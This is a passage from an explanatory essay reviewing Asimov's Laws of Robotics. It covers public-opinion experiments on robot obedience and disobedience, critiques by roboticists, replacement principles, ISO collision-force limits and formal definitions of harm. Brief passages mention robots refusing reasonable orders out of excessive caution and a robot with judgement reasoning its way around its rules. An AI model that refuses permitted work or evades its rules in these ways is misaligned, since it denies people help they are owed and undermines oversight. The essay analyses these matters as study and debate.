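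They do care about fault, though. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, in which a rescuer can save either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who caused it. Participants thought better of a robot that saved the innocent victim. In the version that *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes, two drunk people have caused an emergency at sea, and a human lifeguard can save whomever he likes without attracting extra criticism, but a robot cannot. These findings count against the view that people simply want machines to save as many lives as possible. They are also a problem for the First Law, which does not distinguish between innocent people and those at fault.

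*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025) reports another exception. Participants in its experiments generally preferred saving two pedestrians to saving one. When the choice was between one driver and two pedestrians, they expected a human driver to save the pedestrians but were more tolerant of an AI that protected the person in the car.

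### Patients who refuse and orders to override them

In the studies so far, the people in danger presumably want to be saved. Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues in Finland used a story set in 2035 in which a patient refuses medication. The supervising doctor tells a nurse, who is either a human or a robot, to make sure the patient takes it. The nurse either medicates the patient by force or leaves the patient alone. Under the Laws, the robot has two reasons to medicate the patient, the doctor's order and the duty to prevent possible harm, and only the ban on injuring people might stop it.

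Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, first tested this on 135 visitors to a public library in Espoo. The visitors preferred the nurse who disobeyed. They also rated forced medication by a robot about one point lower, on a seven-point scale, than the same act by a human. When the nurse respected the patient's refusal, the ratings did not depend on whether the nurse was a robot or a human.

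The researchers then tested whether the result would disappear under other conditions. In an online experiment with 981 people, they described the nurse as either skilled or error-prone. Participants still rated the robot that used force worse than the human, by roughly 0.6 points in both versions. The pattern also held in another experiment, where the patient was found dead or alive the next day, and in a fourth, with 500 people, where an AI replaced the supervising doctor. The only clear exception was that participants preferred an incompetent human nurse to follow orders.

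This is strong evidence against an unlimited inaction clause, but the medication in the story was not absolutely necessary, so the robot was overriding the patient for a fairly modest benefit. Laakasuo and colleagues cite earlier work by Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems in which people's opinion of an insistent care robot depended partly on how ill the patient was. People might be less approving of a robot that let a patient die because the patient refused an injection.

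People may also want incompatible things from a nurse. In the *Ethics 4.0* study, participants rated a nurse who respected a patient's refusal of medication as warmer and more moral, but rated one who overrode it as more competent and trustworthy. A hospital that chooses robots by one of these ratings might get robots that do worse on the other.

In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues report eight experiments with 5,837 participants. People approved less of an AI doctor than of a human one for withdrawing life support, typically from an unconscious patient. The gap disappeared if the doctor kept the patient alive or actively ended a patient's life, for example by removing a respirator at the patient's request. Equal ratings don't prove that people approve of an AI giving lethal injections, but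 the First Law would forbid it whatever the patient wanted.

In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, about ten dangerous orders, such as a supervisor telling a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. Participants' average trust rating was 2.84 out of 7 for robots that complied, 6.11 for robots that refused and expressed concern, and 6.20 for robots that refused and proposed something safer, such as fetching a trolley. This supports Asimov's decision to put safety above obedience. However, all ten orders were clearly risky and every refusal came with a considerate explanation, so the study did not test how people rate a robot that just says no, or one that refuses a reasonable order out of excessive caution.

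Some people come up with the same ranking unprompted. One participant quoted in *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* thought a robot needs "some kind of morality" to stop people from using it to harm others, but found it hard to say what is right and wrong.

Attitudes to harm are different in war. *AI in the Sky* describes a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would endanger a child, where cancelling the strike risks a terrorist attack. Among the participants who were willing to judge a machine morally, more than 80% said it should launch the strike, and they said the same of a human pilot. A robot that literally followed the First Law's ban on harming humans could not launch it. Participants blamed a human pilot more for disobeying orders and cancelling the strike than for launching it, apparently because soldiers belong to a chain of command, but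 they blamed a machine less for disobeying.

### Sacrificing robots

The Third Law ranks a robot's survival last. To test whether people agree, Sari Nijssen, Markus Paulus and their colleagues ran two experiments asking participants if they would sacrifice one individual to save a group of injured humans. The individual was a person, a humanoid robot or an obviously mechanical one. *Caring About Robots* (2019) reports that participants were more willing to sacrifice robots than humans, which is consistent with the Law, but some refused to sacrifice a robot at all.

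Participants were less willing to sacrifice the robot if they had read a story about its thoughts and experiences. A story about its feelings had more effect than one about its ability to act on its own initiative. In *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), a press release from his university, LMU, Paulus warns against making robots too human, since this could get in the way of their job of helping people. Engineers who want people to rank a robot's survival last, as the Third Law does, might therefore avoid giving a bomb-disposal robot a face that expresses sadness.

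People are less sentimental about robots in general. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) found that participants initially opposed nearly every right it listed for robots and AI systems, with a right to life among the least popular. The exception was protection from cruel treatment. These views would fit well with Susan Leigh Anderson's worry about bullies, since someone can accept sacrificing a robot in an emergency and still object to torturing it.

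### How much a story can show

All these findings depend on people's reactions to a few sentences of fiction, and small changes in wording can greatly affect the results. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, participants at first judged humans more intentional and responsible when an action turned out badly. After the researchers removed phrases describing the agent's state of mind and clarified the question about responsibility, people instead saw more intention behind good outcomes, for both robots and humans. *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous* (2015) warns that emotional wording and descriptions that make a machine sound human can cause similar problems in surveys about autonomous weapons. Wasielewska called all her robots "humanoid" and "intelligent", which may be why several students insisted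 on treating them like people.

Vignette experiments also assume that the robot should be making the decision. In nine studies reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found that people generally did not want machines to make moral decisions about driving, law, medicine or war. A participant who prefers one choice to another may therefore still want a human to make it.

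People's behaviour can differ from any of these ratings. Those who rate a reckless robot 2.84 for trust on a questionnaire might still follow it in a fire. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) filled a building with artificial smoke and had a robot guide people towards an exit. All 26 participants followed it, although half had watched the same robot navigate badly a few minutes before.

### Which parts of the Laws people accept

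The rule that safety outranks obedience has the best support of anything in the Laws. People also mostly accept that robots are more expendable than humans, but this doesn't establish whether a robot should destroy itself on a casual order. The inaction clause has strong support when strangers are about to die and little when a competent adult has refused help. The absolute ban on injuring people has the least support, since participants wanted robots to divert trains, launch missiles and hit thieves. The experiments barely test the duty to obey anyone, because the orders come from doctors, supervisors and officers, never from a passing stranger who wants something harmless.

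It is hard to know how well these findings hold across countries. The Moral Machine has the widest coverage, and its countries fell into three broad groups. The preference for saving the young was weaker in the mainly Asian group, and people in countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covered 36 studies and identified culture as one influence on whether people see a machine as a moral agent. Opinions also vary within countries. Among Wasielewska's students, the more progressive liked the Laws for robots less, often because they thought robots and humans deserved similar treatment.

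The evidence on obedience and forced treatment comes largely from Finland, Ukraine and English-speaking internet users. Kuzmenko and Shvai consider their numbers provisional until someone repeats the study with a more varied group.

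## Finding the terms that have no definition

Even when people approve of a rule, a programmer has to work out what its words refer to. The Laws depend mainly on seven terms. For each term, the table gives what a robot would have to detect or predict and one difficult case.

| Term | What the robot must detect or predict | A case that causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Human being | Which of the things around it are people | Robots on Asimov's planet Solaria count only people with a Solarian accent as human. |
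| Injure | What its own movements will do to somebody's body or mind | In the story "Lenny", a robot with a defective brain pushes away a person's arm and breaks it, unaware that the bone could break. |
| Harm | How an action will affect people later as well as now | A parent forcibly restrains a child who is doing something dangerous. The same act by a stranger might count as harm. |
| Inaction | What will happen to everyone within reach if it does nothing | A robot carrying soup passes twenty closed doors, and somebody may have fallen behind any of them. |
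| Order | Whether someone is giving an instruction, and what they want done | Someone tells a robot to pull a control bar "firmly". The robot is far stronger than a person, so it bends the bar and ruins the controls. |
| Existence | What counts as the robot, and what would end it | An engineer erases a robot's memory and installs new software in the same body. |
| Conflict | Whether carrying out an order would hurt anyone, and how likely that is | Any drive to work carries a small risk of a crash, so an order to drive someone there conflicts slightly with the First Law. |

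The stories about the arm and the bar are among those that Clarke collected, and the parent is Aaron Sloman's example.

Engineers have come closest to dealing with "existence", though it sounds like the most philosophical of the seven terms. In *Beyond Asimov* (2009), Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots, and David Woods, who studies the safety of automation, reviewed the Laws against the robots of their day. They point out that even a cheap Roomba vacuum cleaner detects stairs it could fall down. Since the 1960s engineers have also had software that stops an operator from driving a robot into an obstacle unless explicitly ordered to allow it. Many expensive robots still lacked it, perhaps because the sensors cost money and customers were too confident that nothing would go wrong. A vacuum cleaner can avoid stairs without anyone having settled what its existence consists of, and a rough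 definition is often enough for a machine with one job in one kind of place.

### Who counts as a human being

The Solarian robots attack strangers without breaking the First Law, because by their definition the strangers aren't people. The defence analyst Peter W. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov’s Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, compares robots of this kind to ethnic cleansing. One of Asimov's characters concludes that the Laws "might be whatever those who design robots define them to be". Clarke lists skin colour, height and accent as features that a designer could add to the definition. In another of Asimov's novels, a robot's master can persuade it without reprogramming that a short visitor isn't human, because everyone on its planet is tall.

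The robots in *Robots and Empire* settle on a better definition of a human being, as any member of the species *Homo sapiens*. That removes the prejudice, but a robot can't test the DNA of everyone it meets. It has to go by signs such as shape, movement, warmth or a voice, and each of these can mislead it. Murphy gives an example in CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post on the website of a rescue-robotics centre. A researcher told the press that a robot met the First Law because it avoided people, but it was avoiding heat sources, "and people happen to be warm". Presumably it would also have avoided a radiator, and been less likely to avoid somebody in a thick insulated suit.

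A robot may also have a good definition and not realise that anyone is present for it to apply to. In *The Naked Sun* (1957), Asimov's detective imagines a warship with a robot brain and no crew. It might assume that all other ships are empty too, and destroy them without believing that it was harming anyone. A demolition robot that takes an occupied building to be vacant would make the same mistake.

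Clarke also worries that people with artificial limbs and organs might blur the line between human and machine. This seems less urgent, because hardly anyone thinks a pacemaker makes a patient less human, and a robot that identifies people by shape and movement wouldn't detect the pacemaker.

A more practical difficulty is that a designer would want "human being" to mean different things in the First Law and the Second. The definition should be broad when the robot is protecting people. If a shape under a blanket might be a person, the robot should treat it as one, since a mistake usually causes only a short delay. Clarke mentions a story in which a very lifelike robot confuses an ordinary one and slows its reactions. The definition should be narrower for obedience, because otherwise the robot may take orders from a voice on television. An engineer would therefore probably have to split Asimov's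 single term into two.

### Injuries a robot doesn't foresee

In *The Naked Sun*, a human tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it. The person who drinks the milk dies, and neither robot knew it was taking part in a murder. The detective complains that roboticists have left some words out of the First Law, which he says forbids a robot to do anything that *to its knowledge* would injure a human being.

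His version is more realistic, since no machine can avoid dangers that it has no means of knowing about. But it also means that the less a robot knows, the more easily it satisfies the Law. A robot with no training in first aid could drag an accident victim out of the road and damage the spinal cord without breaking the amended Law. A manufacturer could improve its robots' compliance by giving them fewer sensors. To prevent this, the Laws would have to specify how much a robot ought to know and how hard it must look before it acts, and they don't.

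Orders depend on unstated knowledge too. Household robots in the same novel clear away the evidence at a murder scene because no one thought to tell them to leave it. Another of Asimov's characters says you can't tell a robot to find out what is wrong with a machine, as you could tell a man, because you can't give precise orders about a fault you know nothing about. Murphy and Woods add that people give instructions by gesture, posture and facial expression, and that experienced teams develop their own codes that an outsider couldn't follow.

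### What five researchers told Lee McCauley

Around 2006, Lee McCauley, a researcher at the University of Memphis, noticed that Asimov had fully expected real robots to have the Laws. He wondered whether Asimov might have a point, so he emailed a handful of researchers he had met or whose papers he knew and asked how far anyone could implement the Laws. Nearly all of them replied, and he put five of the answers on his university web page.

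James Kuffner of Carnegie Mellon University objected to the laws' wording. He wrote that computers deal only with logical and numerical problems, and that he didn't know how to encode "come to harm" for a computer. Sloman also blamed vagueness, and added that preventing harm to one person can harm another, that what helps someone today can hurt them later, and that Asimov's text gives no way to resolve such cases.

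Doug Blank, of Bryn Mawr College, thought that robots lacked the concepts they would need to follow the laws. Most couldn't recognise a person, which he considered the easiest of these concepts. They would also have to understand harm, intentions and the self, and predict the results of an action before taking it. Blank doubted that a robot capable of all this would run on tidy rules. He expected its behaviour to emerge from many simpler systems, and thought it would follow a spoken rule about as well as people do. An engineer couldn't build the rule in at a lower level without knowing the system's internal language, and Blank compared doing so to performing brain surgery on people to stop them breaking the law.

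David Bourne, also of Carnegie Mellon, stressed that a robot can't predict with certainty whether its next instruction will drive it through a human being. If it looks before it moves, it may still fail to see the danger. Looking is also an action with possible consequences, which the robot would have to check as well, and so on without end. Bourne still thought the robot should look, even though it could never be certain.

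Maja Matarić, of the University of Southern California, wrote that roboticists all know the Laws but don't take them seriously enough to put them in textbooks. In her experience, the software that keeps a robot safe is complex, spread throughout its control system, and hard to break down into a hierarchy of rules. She was also the most sympathetic of the five, writing that "the spirit is very much alive and well" because the aims behind the Laws are a priority for any robot that deals with people.

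None of the five thought engineers could simply install the Laws as Asimov wrote them, but they had two different objections. Kuffner and Sloman mainly objected that the terms are ambiguous, while Blank, Bourne and Matarić mainly objected that the Laws don't suit the machines people actually build. Better technology may well make the Laws suit real machines, but it does little to resolve the ambiguity. The Solarian robots, for example, already hear accents accurately, so a better microphone would only help them apply their definition of a human more thoroughly.

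McCauley himself called the replies unscientific, and they came from only five people, chosen by the person asking. Similar remarks are easy to find. Singer quotes Rodney Brooks of iRobot, who said his robots don't follow the Laws because "I can't build Asimov's laws in them," and the roboticist Daniel Wilson, who complained that the rules are in English and asked, "How the heck do you program that?" The agreement looks real, but nobody seems to have surveyed roboticists properly. The evidence comes from a couple of dozen people who either chose to write about the subject or were asked about it.

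### Clarke's case against any set of rules

Clarke went further than McCauley's correspondents. In *IEEE Computer* in 1993 and 1994, he concluded that no set of rules, Asimov's or anyone else's, can reliably constrain robots.

He begins by arguing that words are ambiguous because their meaning depends on context, so a robot has to use judgement to apply any rule that contains words. But a robot with judgement can also reason its way around the rule. One of Asimov's human characters cynically restates the First Law to say that a robot must not hurt anyone unless it can think of a way to prove that the hurt is for that person's ultimate good.

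Adding more rules doesn't help much, because each one brings in more terms that somebody has to define. Clarke had to write several extra laws to explain how the robots in the stories behave. A robot must do the job it was programmed for, and it must not help to build a robot that lacks the Laws. A "meta-law" forbids it to act at all unless the Laws govern its actions. Other laws would have to cover when one robot obeys another. Clarke expected that if people tried to agree on a real set of laws, politics would leave them with "fuzzy generalities" that no programmer could use.

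Part of his evidence is weak. Asimov wrote the stories to make the Laws go wrong, so the number of failures in them is a poor guide to how often a real robot would fail. "Reliably" is also a high standard. Traffic law doesn't reliably constrain drivers either, but few people would abolish it. The point about judgement is better because it doesn't depend on the stories. Anyone who writes "harm" into a rule leaves part of the decision to the person or machine that applies it.

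### Rules for the people who build robots

Murphy and Woods think that the biggest problem with the First Law is that it makes the robot responsible for safety. In law a robot is a product. When one hurts somebody, the people affected look for whoever set it up wrongly or failed to stop it. So *Beyond Asimov* proposes three replacements, of which the first is addressed to humans:

1. A human may not deploy a robot unless the people and the robot, as a working system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
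2. A robot must deal with each person in a way that suits that person's role.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it hands over control smoothly and keeps to the other two laws.

Some of Murphy and Woods's proposals are concrete. They want robots to carry recorders like aircraft black boxes, and to stop or return home when they lose their signal, which many robots in 2009 didn't do. They complain that university researchers had got used to asking for forgiveness instead of permission. In 1995, a Carnegie Mellon team set off from Pittsburgh for Los Angeles in a self-driving car without all the required permits, and was stopped in Kansas.

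The replacements are not much more precise than the originals. "The highest standards of ethics" is at least as vague as "harm", but a company can look up the standards, ask a lawyer, and argue about the answer in court. The second replacement lacks this advantage because the robot itself must recognise a nurse, a visitor or a hacker and work out what each may ask of it. *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) objects that these laws, like Asimov's, assume a robot can make moral decisions. Murphy and Woods accept part of this, since they call it ironic that their laws call for more capable robots. They kept to three laws to mirror Asimov's, but on the CRASAR site Murphy agrees with Woods that anyone who really wants laws would do better to start over.

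A British group dropped the robot as the subject altogether. In September 2010 two of the UK's research councils brought together people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences, who drafted five principles and published them online the next year. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, reprint them with a commentary. In short:

- Nobody should design robots mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
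- Humans are the responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
- Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
- Makers should not use a robot's apparent feelings to exploit vulnerable users.
- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Joanna Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, says that the group intended the first three principles as corrections of Asimov's Laws. Another member, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2011), introduced the whole set as an update of Asimov's Laws and addressed it to everyone from researchers to the people who maintain robots. In correcting the Third Law, the group deleted a draft phrase that would have let owners build self-defence into a robot. As a result, the principles don't allow anyone to arm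 a robot against thieves, for instance with a taser.

Boden and colleagues reject the Laws for two reasons. They ask how a robot could know all the ways a person might come to harm, or how it could obey every order when people themselves get confused about what instructions mean. Their more important objection is that the Laws address robots as if they were people, when any law must apply to the humans who design and use robots.

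Their own principles still contain terms that need defining. Boddington (2016), in *ESPCR Principles of Robotics*, notes that what counts as safe depends on how the robot's task is described, and that its exact task within a larger system may be hard to specify. A robot that carries trays safely may not be safe if staff have come to rely on it to notice who hasn't eaten.

The European Parliament's 2017 recital about machine code similarly addresses the Laws to people instead of robots. A committee version, in the European Parliament (2017) report on robotics, addressed them to people only "until such time, if ever" as robots became self-aware. The adopted text drops that condition and explicitly covers robots that are autonomous and can learn.

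Other recitals in the resolution leave more doubt about whether responsibility will always lead back to a person. According to one, the more autonomous robots are, the less anyone can treat them as simple tools, and when a robot makes its own decisions, the traditional rules may not identify who should pay for the damage. The British group holds that a human will always be to blame, and suggests a register of responsible owners like the one for cars. Legislators could adopt either view, so "responsibility lies with people" is better understood as a sensible policy than as a fact about robots that Asimov overlooked.

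This objection to the Laws is also weaker than it first appears, because holding people responsible for a robot's failures doesn't settle how the robot should behave. If a court will hold the manufacturer liable whenever a care robot scalds a resident, the manufacturer has an excellent reason to build a robot that doesn't scald people, but its engineers still need a specification of what the robot must avoid.

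### Robots built to do harm

Singer's main objection is that much of the money for robotics research comes from the military, which wants the opposite of all three Laws. It arms Reaper drones with Hellfire missiles in order to harm people. It doesn't want robots that obey any human, since that would include enemies such as Osama bin Laden. And it often sends robots on dangerous missions precisely because losing them is acceptable. Murphy and Woods likewise call the First Law an anachronism, and mention the robotic border guards that South Korea had shown in videos.

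This is a good reason to expect that armed robots will never follow the First Law, but it has no bearing on whether a care robot could or should. On the Third Law, Singer's example even supports Asimov, who ranked a robot's survival last so that people could order it into danger.

The British principles make an exception for weapons used for national security. Sharkey (2017), in *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill*, argues against that principle on ethical, legal and other grounds. He and Singer start from the same fact about armies, but Singer takes it as a reason to discuss the ethics of the people behind the machines instead of Asimov, while Sharkey wants to keep the decision to kill away from robots.

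### Which complaints still hold in 2026

Some of the objections are out of date. AI models now routinely pick out people in photographs, and a model given a picture of a toddler beside a hot stove can describe what might happen next. So Blank's complaint that robots can't see a person as a person no longer holds in general. Murphy and Woods wrote in 2009 that robust understanding of ordinary language was just beyond the frontier of AI, but that is no longer true. Wilson's question about how to program English also has an answer of sorts, since a language model can read the Laws as written.

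Other objections still partly hold. Murphy and Woods also said that robots can't recognise humans *infallibly*, and that remains true, especially when people are in smoke, in the dark or under a blanket. Bourne's regress still limits what any machine can determine about its next move, however good its cameras are. It is also easier for a robot to describe a danger in a picture than to act on it in time while carrying a tray. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) imagines care-home robots in 2036 that detect hazards, generate possible outcomes and choose the safest plan in a fraction of a second, which is roughly what the First Law requires.

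Of the points about machinery, Matarić's has held up best. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and sorted the field into physical safety, cybersecurity and software, standards and regulation, and ethics and society. Physical safety alone includes avoiding collisions, building in parts that yield on contact, and controlling the robot when its hardware fails or it falls over. No short list of rules could replace that work, but one could still guide it, much as "do no harm" guides surgeons without teaching them to operate. Blank's remark about brain surgery has also held up. Engineers train the neural networks in current models instead of writing them rule by rule, so there is no line of code where someone could add the First Law.

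Several of the critics would accept the Laws in that general role. Murphy and Woods say that they wrote their replacements to respect the Laws' intent. McCauley decided that the Laws were impractical, then proposed that roboticists preserve the Laws' spirit by holding themselves to something like the Hippocratic oath. Clarke reports that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, traced his fascination with robots to reading *I, Robot* as a teenager and later asked Asimov to write the foreword to his robotics manual.

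Progress has done least to resolve Kuffner and Sloman's complaint. A capable model can list a dozen ways a resident's evening might go badly, from a fall on the stairs to a quarrel with her daughter, but somebody still has to decide which of them count as harm.

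## Choosing a definition of harm

Industrial engineers have already defined one kind of harm, the kind caused by physical contact. Many factories use *collaborative robots*, arms that work beside people without a fence. Such an arm will eventually bump into someone or trap a hand, so engineers consult tables of how hard it may press on each part of the body. Computer scientists have proposed two broader definitions. One compares how a person fares with how they would have fared if the robot had acted differently, and the other measures how much control a person has over what happens next.

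### How hard a robot may press

The tables come from ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification published by the International Organization for Standardization, which noted that it expected the values to change. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes material from the specification.

The limits cover 29 places on the body. Each place has one limit for total force and another for pressure, which is the force divided by the area of contact. The pressure limit matters most for corners and edges:

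permitted force = pressure limit × contact area, up to the force limit

ISO limits the pressure a robot may apply when squeezing a person's temple to 110 newtons per square centimetre, so a corner that touches half a square centimetre may press with up to 55 newtons, about the weight of 5.6 litres of water.

DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains where the numbers came from. The insurers assumed that nobody could rule out collisions, so they tried to keep the effects "low and tolerable". They searched published injury data, then worked with the University of Mainz on a map of pain thresholds. Depending on the risk, an engineer may set the limit where pressure becomes painful or where swelling and small bruises begin.

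Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, described further tests at a Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg. In the clamping tests, a supervisor turned a crank that pushed a rod against a volunteer's body. As soon as it hurt slightly, the volunteer pressed a switch that made the rod spring back. In the impact tests, a pendulum weighing up to about 16 kilograms swung into the same spot, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so they wouldn't tense their muscles before a blow.

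The table compares some of ISO's clamping pressures with the limits that Behrens and Pliske recommend. Ten newtons (N) is about the weight of one kilogram.

| Place | ISO clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Recommended clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Recommended clamping force (N) | Recommended impact force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple | 110 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Jaw muscle | 110 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
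| Forearm muscle | 190 | 60 | 100 | 170 |
| Palm of the dominant hand | 260 | 70 | 190 | 480 |

In most rows, the two pressure limits differ by a factor of more than three. ISO's figures come from over 100 volunteers in Mainz, while Fraunhofer's come from only 11. But Behrens and Pliske don't believe the Mainz figures reflect people's pain thresholds, and they cite a South Korean study with results similar to their own.

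Neither set of limits guarantees a painless collision. Both use the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so three quarters of the volunteers felt slight pain at or below the limit. The Fraunhofer volunteers were also healthy and of working age, and a ninety-year-old with thin skin could well need lower limits all over the body. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there might knock someone unconscious, so Behrens and Pliske estimated its limits from those for the jaw.

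*Trk robota s človekom* ("Collision of a robot with a human"; Povše, Koritnik and colleagues, 2010) reports a Slovenian test of how much pain a robot's blows caused five men aged 25 to 60. An industrial arm moving at up to two metres per second struck each man's forearm 15 times with a flat tool and 15 times with an edged one. It braked as it struck, and was meant to stop one to three centimetres below the surface of the skin. After each blow, the man rated his pain on a slider from 0 (no pain) to 100 (unbearable pain). The highest ratings were 30 (mild) for the flat tool and 44 (moderate) for the edged one. The researchers had first tried the blows on a member of their team, and decided that a pointed tool was too dangerous for volunteers.

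Povše and colleagues also measured the energy each blow delivered per square centimetre of skin. The hardest delivered 0.375 joules, while earlier research put the start of soft-tissue injury at about 2.5 joules. Pain therefore begins well below the level that causes injury, and they argued that designers should use pain as the stricter standard.

A robot that followed the First Law to the letter could not have taken part in this research, which was meant to help robots keep that law, and newspapers enjoyed the irony. Press accounts describe slightly different tests. Marks, in *Robot arm punches human to obey Asimov's rules*, reported that six male colleagues were hit, and TechNewsWorld reported 18 blows each. "Even robots designed to Asimov's laws can collide with people," Povše told the press (UPI, 2010), and he wanted to make sure that such collisions would not be too powerful.

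Force and pressure limits are the most usable definition of harm so far, because an inspector can check them with a gauge. However, they only cover being struck or squeezed, so they miss scalds, theft and failures to rescue. They can even obstruct a rescue, because if a robot may not squeeze a forearm with more than 100 newtons, it probably can't hold up an adult who is falling downstairs. ISO (2016) also states that its specification doesn't apply to non-industrial robots, although the principles may be useful for them.

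### Comparing with what would have happened

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, observed that codes from the Hippocratic oath to Asimov's Laws rely on the word "harm", yet nobody had given it a formal statistical definition. They began with a common view in philosophy, that an action harms you if you would have been better off without it. "Without it" could mean many things, so they have the designer name a *default action* for comparison, such as giving a placebo. The formula is:

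harm = Σ P(y\*) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here y is what actually happened to the person, and y\* is something that might have happened under the default action. P(y\*) is the probability of y\*, given everything known about the case, including how it turned out. U is how good an outcome is for the person. Σ adds up the results for every possible y\*, and "max" replaces negative numbers with zero, so an alternative that would have been worse for the person doesn't cancel out one that would have been better.

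Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Under either treatment, 80% survive, but the deaths have different causes. Per 100 patients:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
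| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Would have died untreated, but survive | 30 | 40 |
| Would have survived untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |

Count survival as 1 and death as 0, and take "no treatment" as the default. Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, so its expected harm is zero. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients in 100, and half of them would have recovered by themselves, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. (This assumes that the allergy is unrelated to a patient's chances of recovering untreated.)

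A robot that maximises expected utility would be indifferent between the treatments, since both score 0.8. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. To give a machine the same preference, they multiply the harm by λ and subtract the result from the score. The number λ represents how much the designer wants to avoid harm. With λ set at 1, treatment 1 still scores 0.8 and treatment 2 falls to 0.7. When they applied the method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

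Richens and colleagues prove that designers can't, in general, avoid these problems by penalising bad outcomes more heavily. Under fairly mild assumptions, any score based only on actions and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in circumstances, even if the designer retrains the machine. To avoid this, the machine needs a model of what causes what, because records of who lived and died don't show who would have lived without the treatment.

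### Whether failing to rescue counts as harm

Suppose a patient with this disease gets no treatment and dies. Richens and colleagues consider two people who might have stood by. The first is a passer-by with no duty of care. Her default action is to do nothing, which is what she did, so the formula gives zero harm, though she may deserve blame for failing to help.

The second is a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1, so giving it is the default. A patient who died untreated would have had a 60% chance of survival with treatment 1, so the doctor's harm is 0.6. The doctor and the passer-by did the same thing and the patient died of the same disease, but the harm differs because the defaults differ.

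The designer therefore decides what the First Law's inaction clause requires by choosing the default. If the default is to stand still, standing still never counts as harm and the clause requires nothing. If the default is to attempt every possible rescue, a robot harms everyone it could have saved and didn't, including the people behind the twenty closed doors. A sensible default lies between these, such as doing what a competent carer on duty would do, but the programmer then has to specify what such a carer would do.

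The verdict also depends on when the comparison starts. In Clarke's example, a robot drops a weight and doesn't catch it. If the designer examines only the failure to catch and compares it with standing still, the robot did no harm. If the comparison starts before the robot let go, the robot killed someone. The second verdict matches common morality, so a designer should apply the formula to whole courses of action instead of single movements.

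### Harm as getting less than one is due

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern replace the default action with a *default utility*, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms somebody if it leaves them below that level and if choosing it over an available alternative caused the worse outcome. Their example is a customer who doesn't tip. This harms a waiter in the United States, who depends on tips and nearly always gets them, but not a waiter in much of Europe, who doesn't expect a tip.

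This gives a fairly good answer to Novak, who wondered whether an AI that may not cause financial loss could take part in commerce. An AI would harm a shopkeeper by robbing her till, because she is entitled to the money in it, but not by buying from a cheaper rival, because she isn't entitled to anyone's business. But the designer has to take these entitlements from law and custom, because the mathematics doesn't supply them.

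Beckers and colleagues object that Richens's default can hide real injuries. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If prescribing the drug is the default, the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that anyone asking whether the drug hurt the patient should compare it with giving no drug. The reply is reasonable, but it means the same event can need different defaults for different questions.

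The two groups also disagree about victims who would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp, mistaking it for the camp of rebels who were about to massacre the refugees. Everyone in the camp would have died whatever the drone did, so simply comparing the outcomes with and without the bombing shows no harm. Their definition holds fixed the fact that the rebels didn't attack, so the bombing counts as the cause of the deaths. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by including only some of the action's effects, but someone has to choose which effects to include.

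In reply, Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river watched by two enemy snipers. One sniper will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. By their reading, Beckers's definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier, although nothing the officer did could have saved him. A robot built on that definition might count every hopeless rescue it didn't attempt as a harm. Most people would agree with Beckers and colleagues about the drone and with Richens and colleagues about the officer, which suggests that neither definition matches common morality in every case.

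The verdict can also depend on which alternatives the designer lists. In another case from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and its driver, Bob, is hurt. If the only alternative was a worse crash, the car harms Bob but has a good excuse. If it could also have alerted Bob, and he would have swerved safely past, it no longer has that excuse. A manufacturer could therefore make its cars look better by giving them fewer options.

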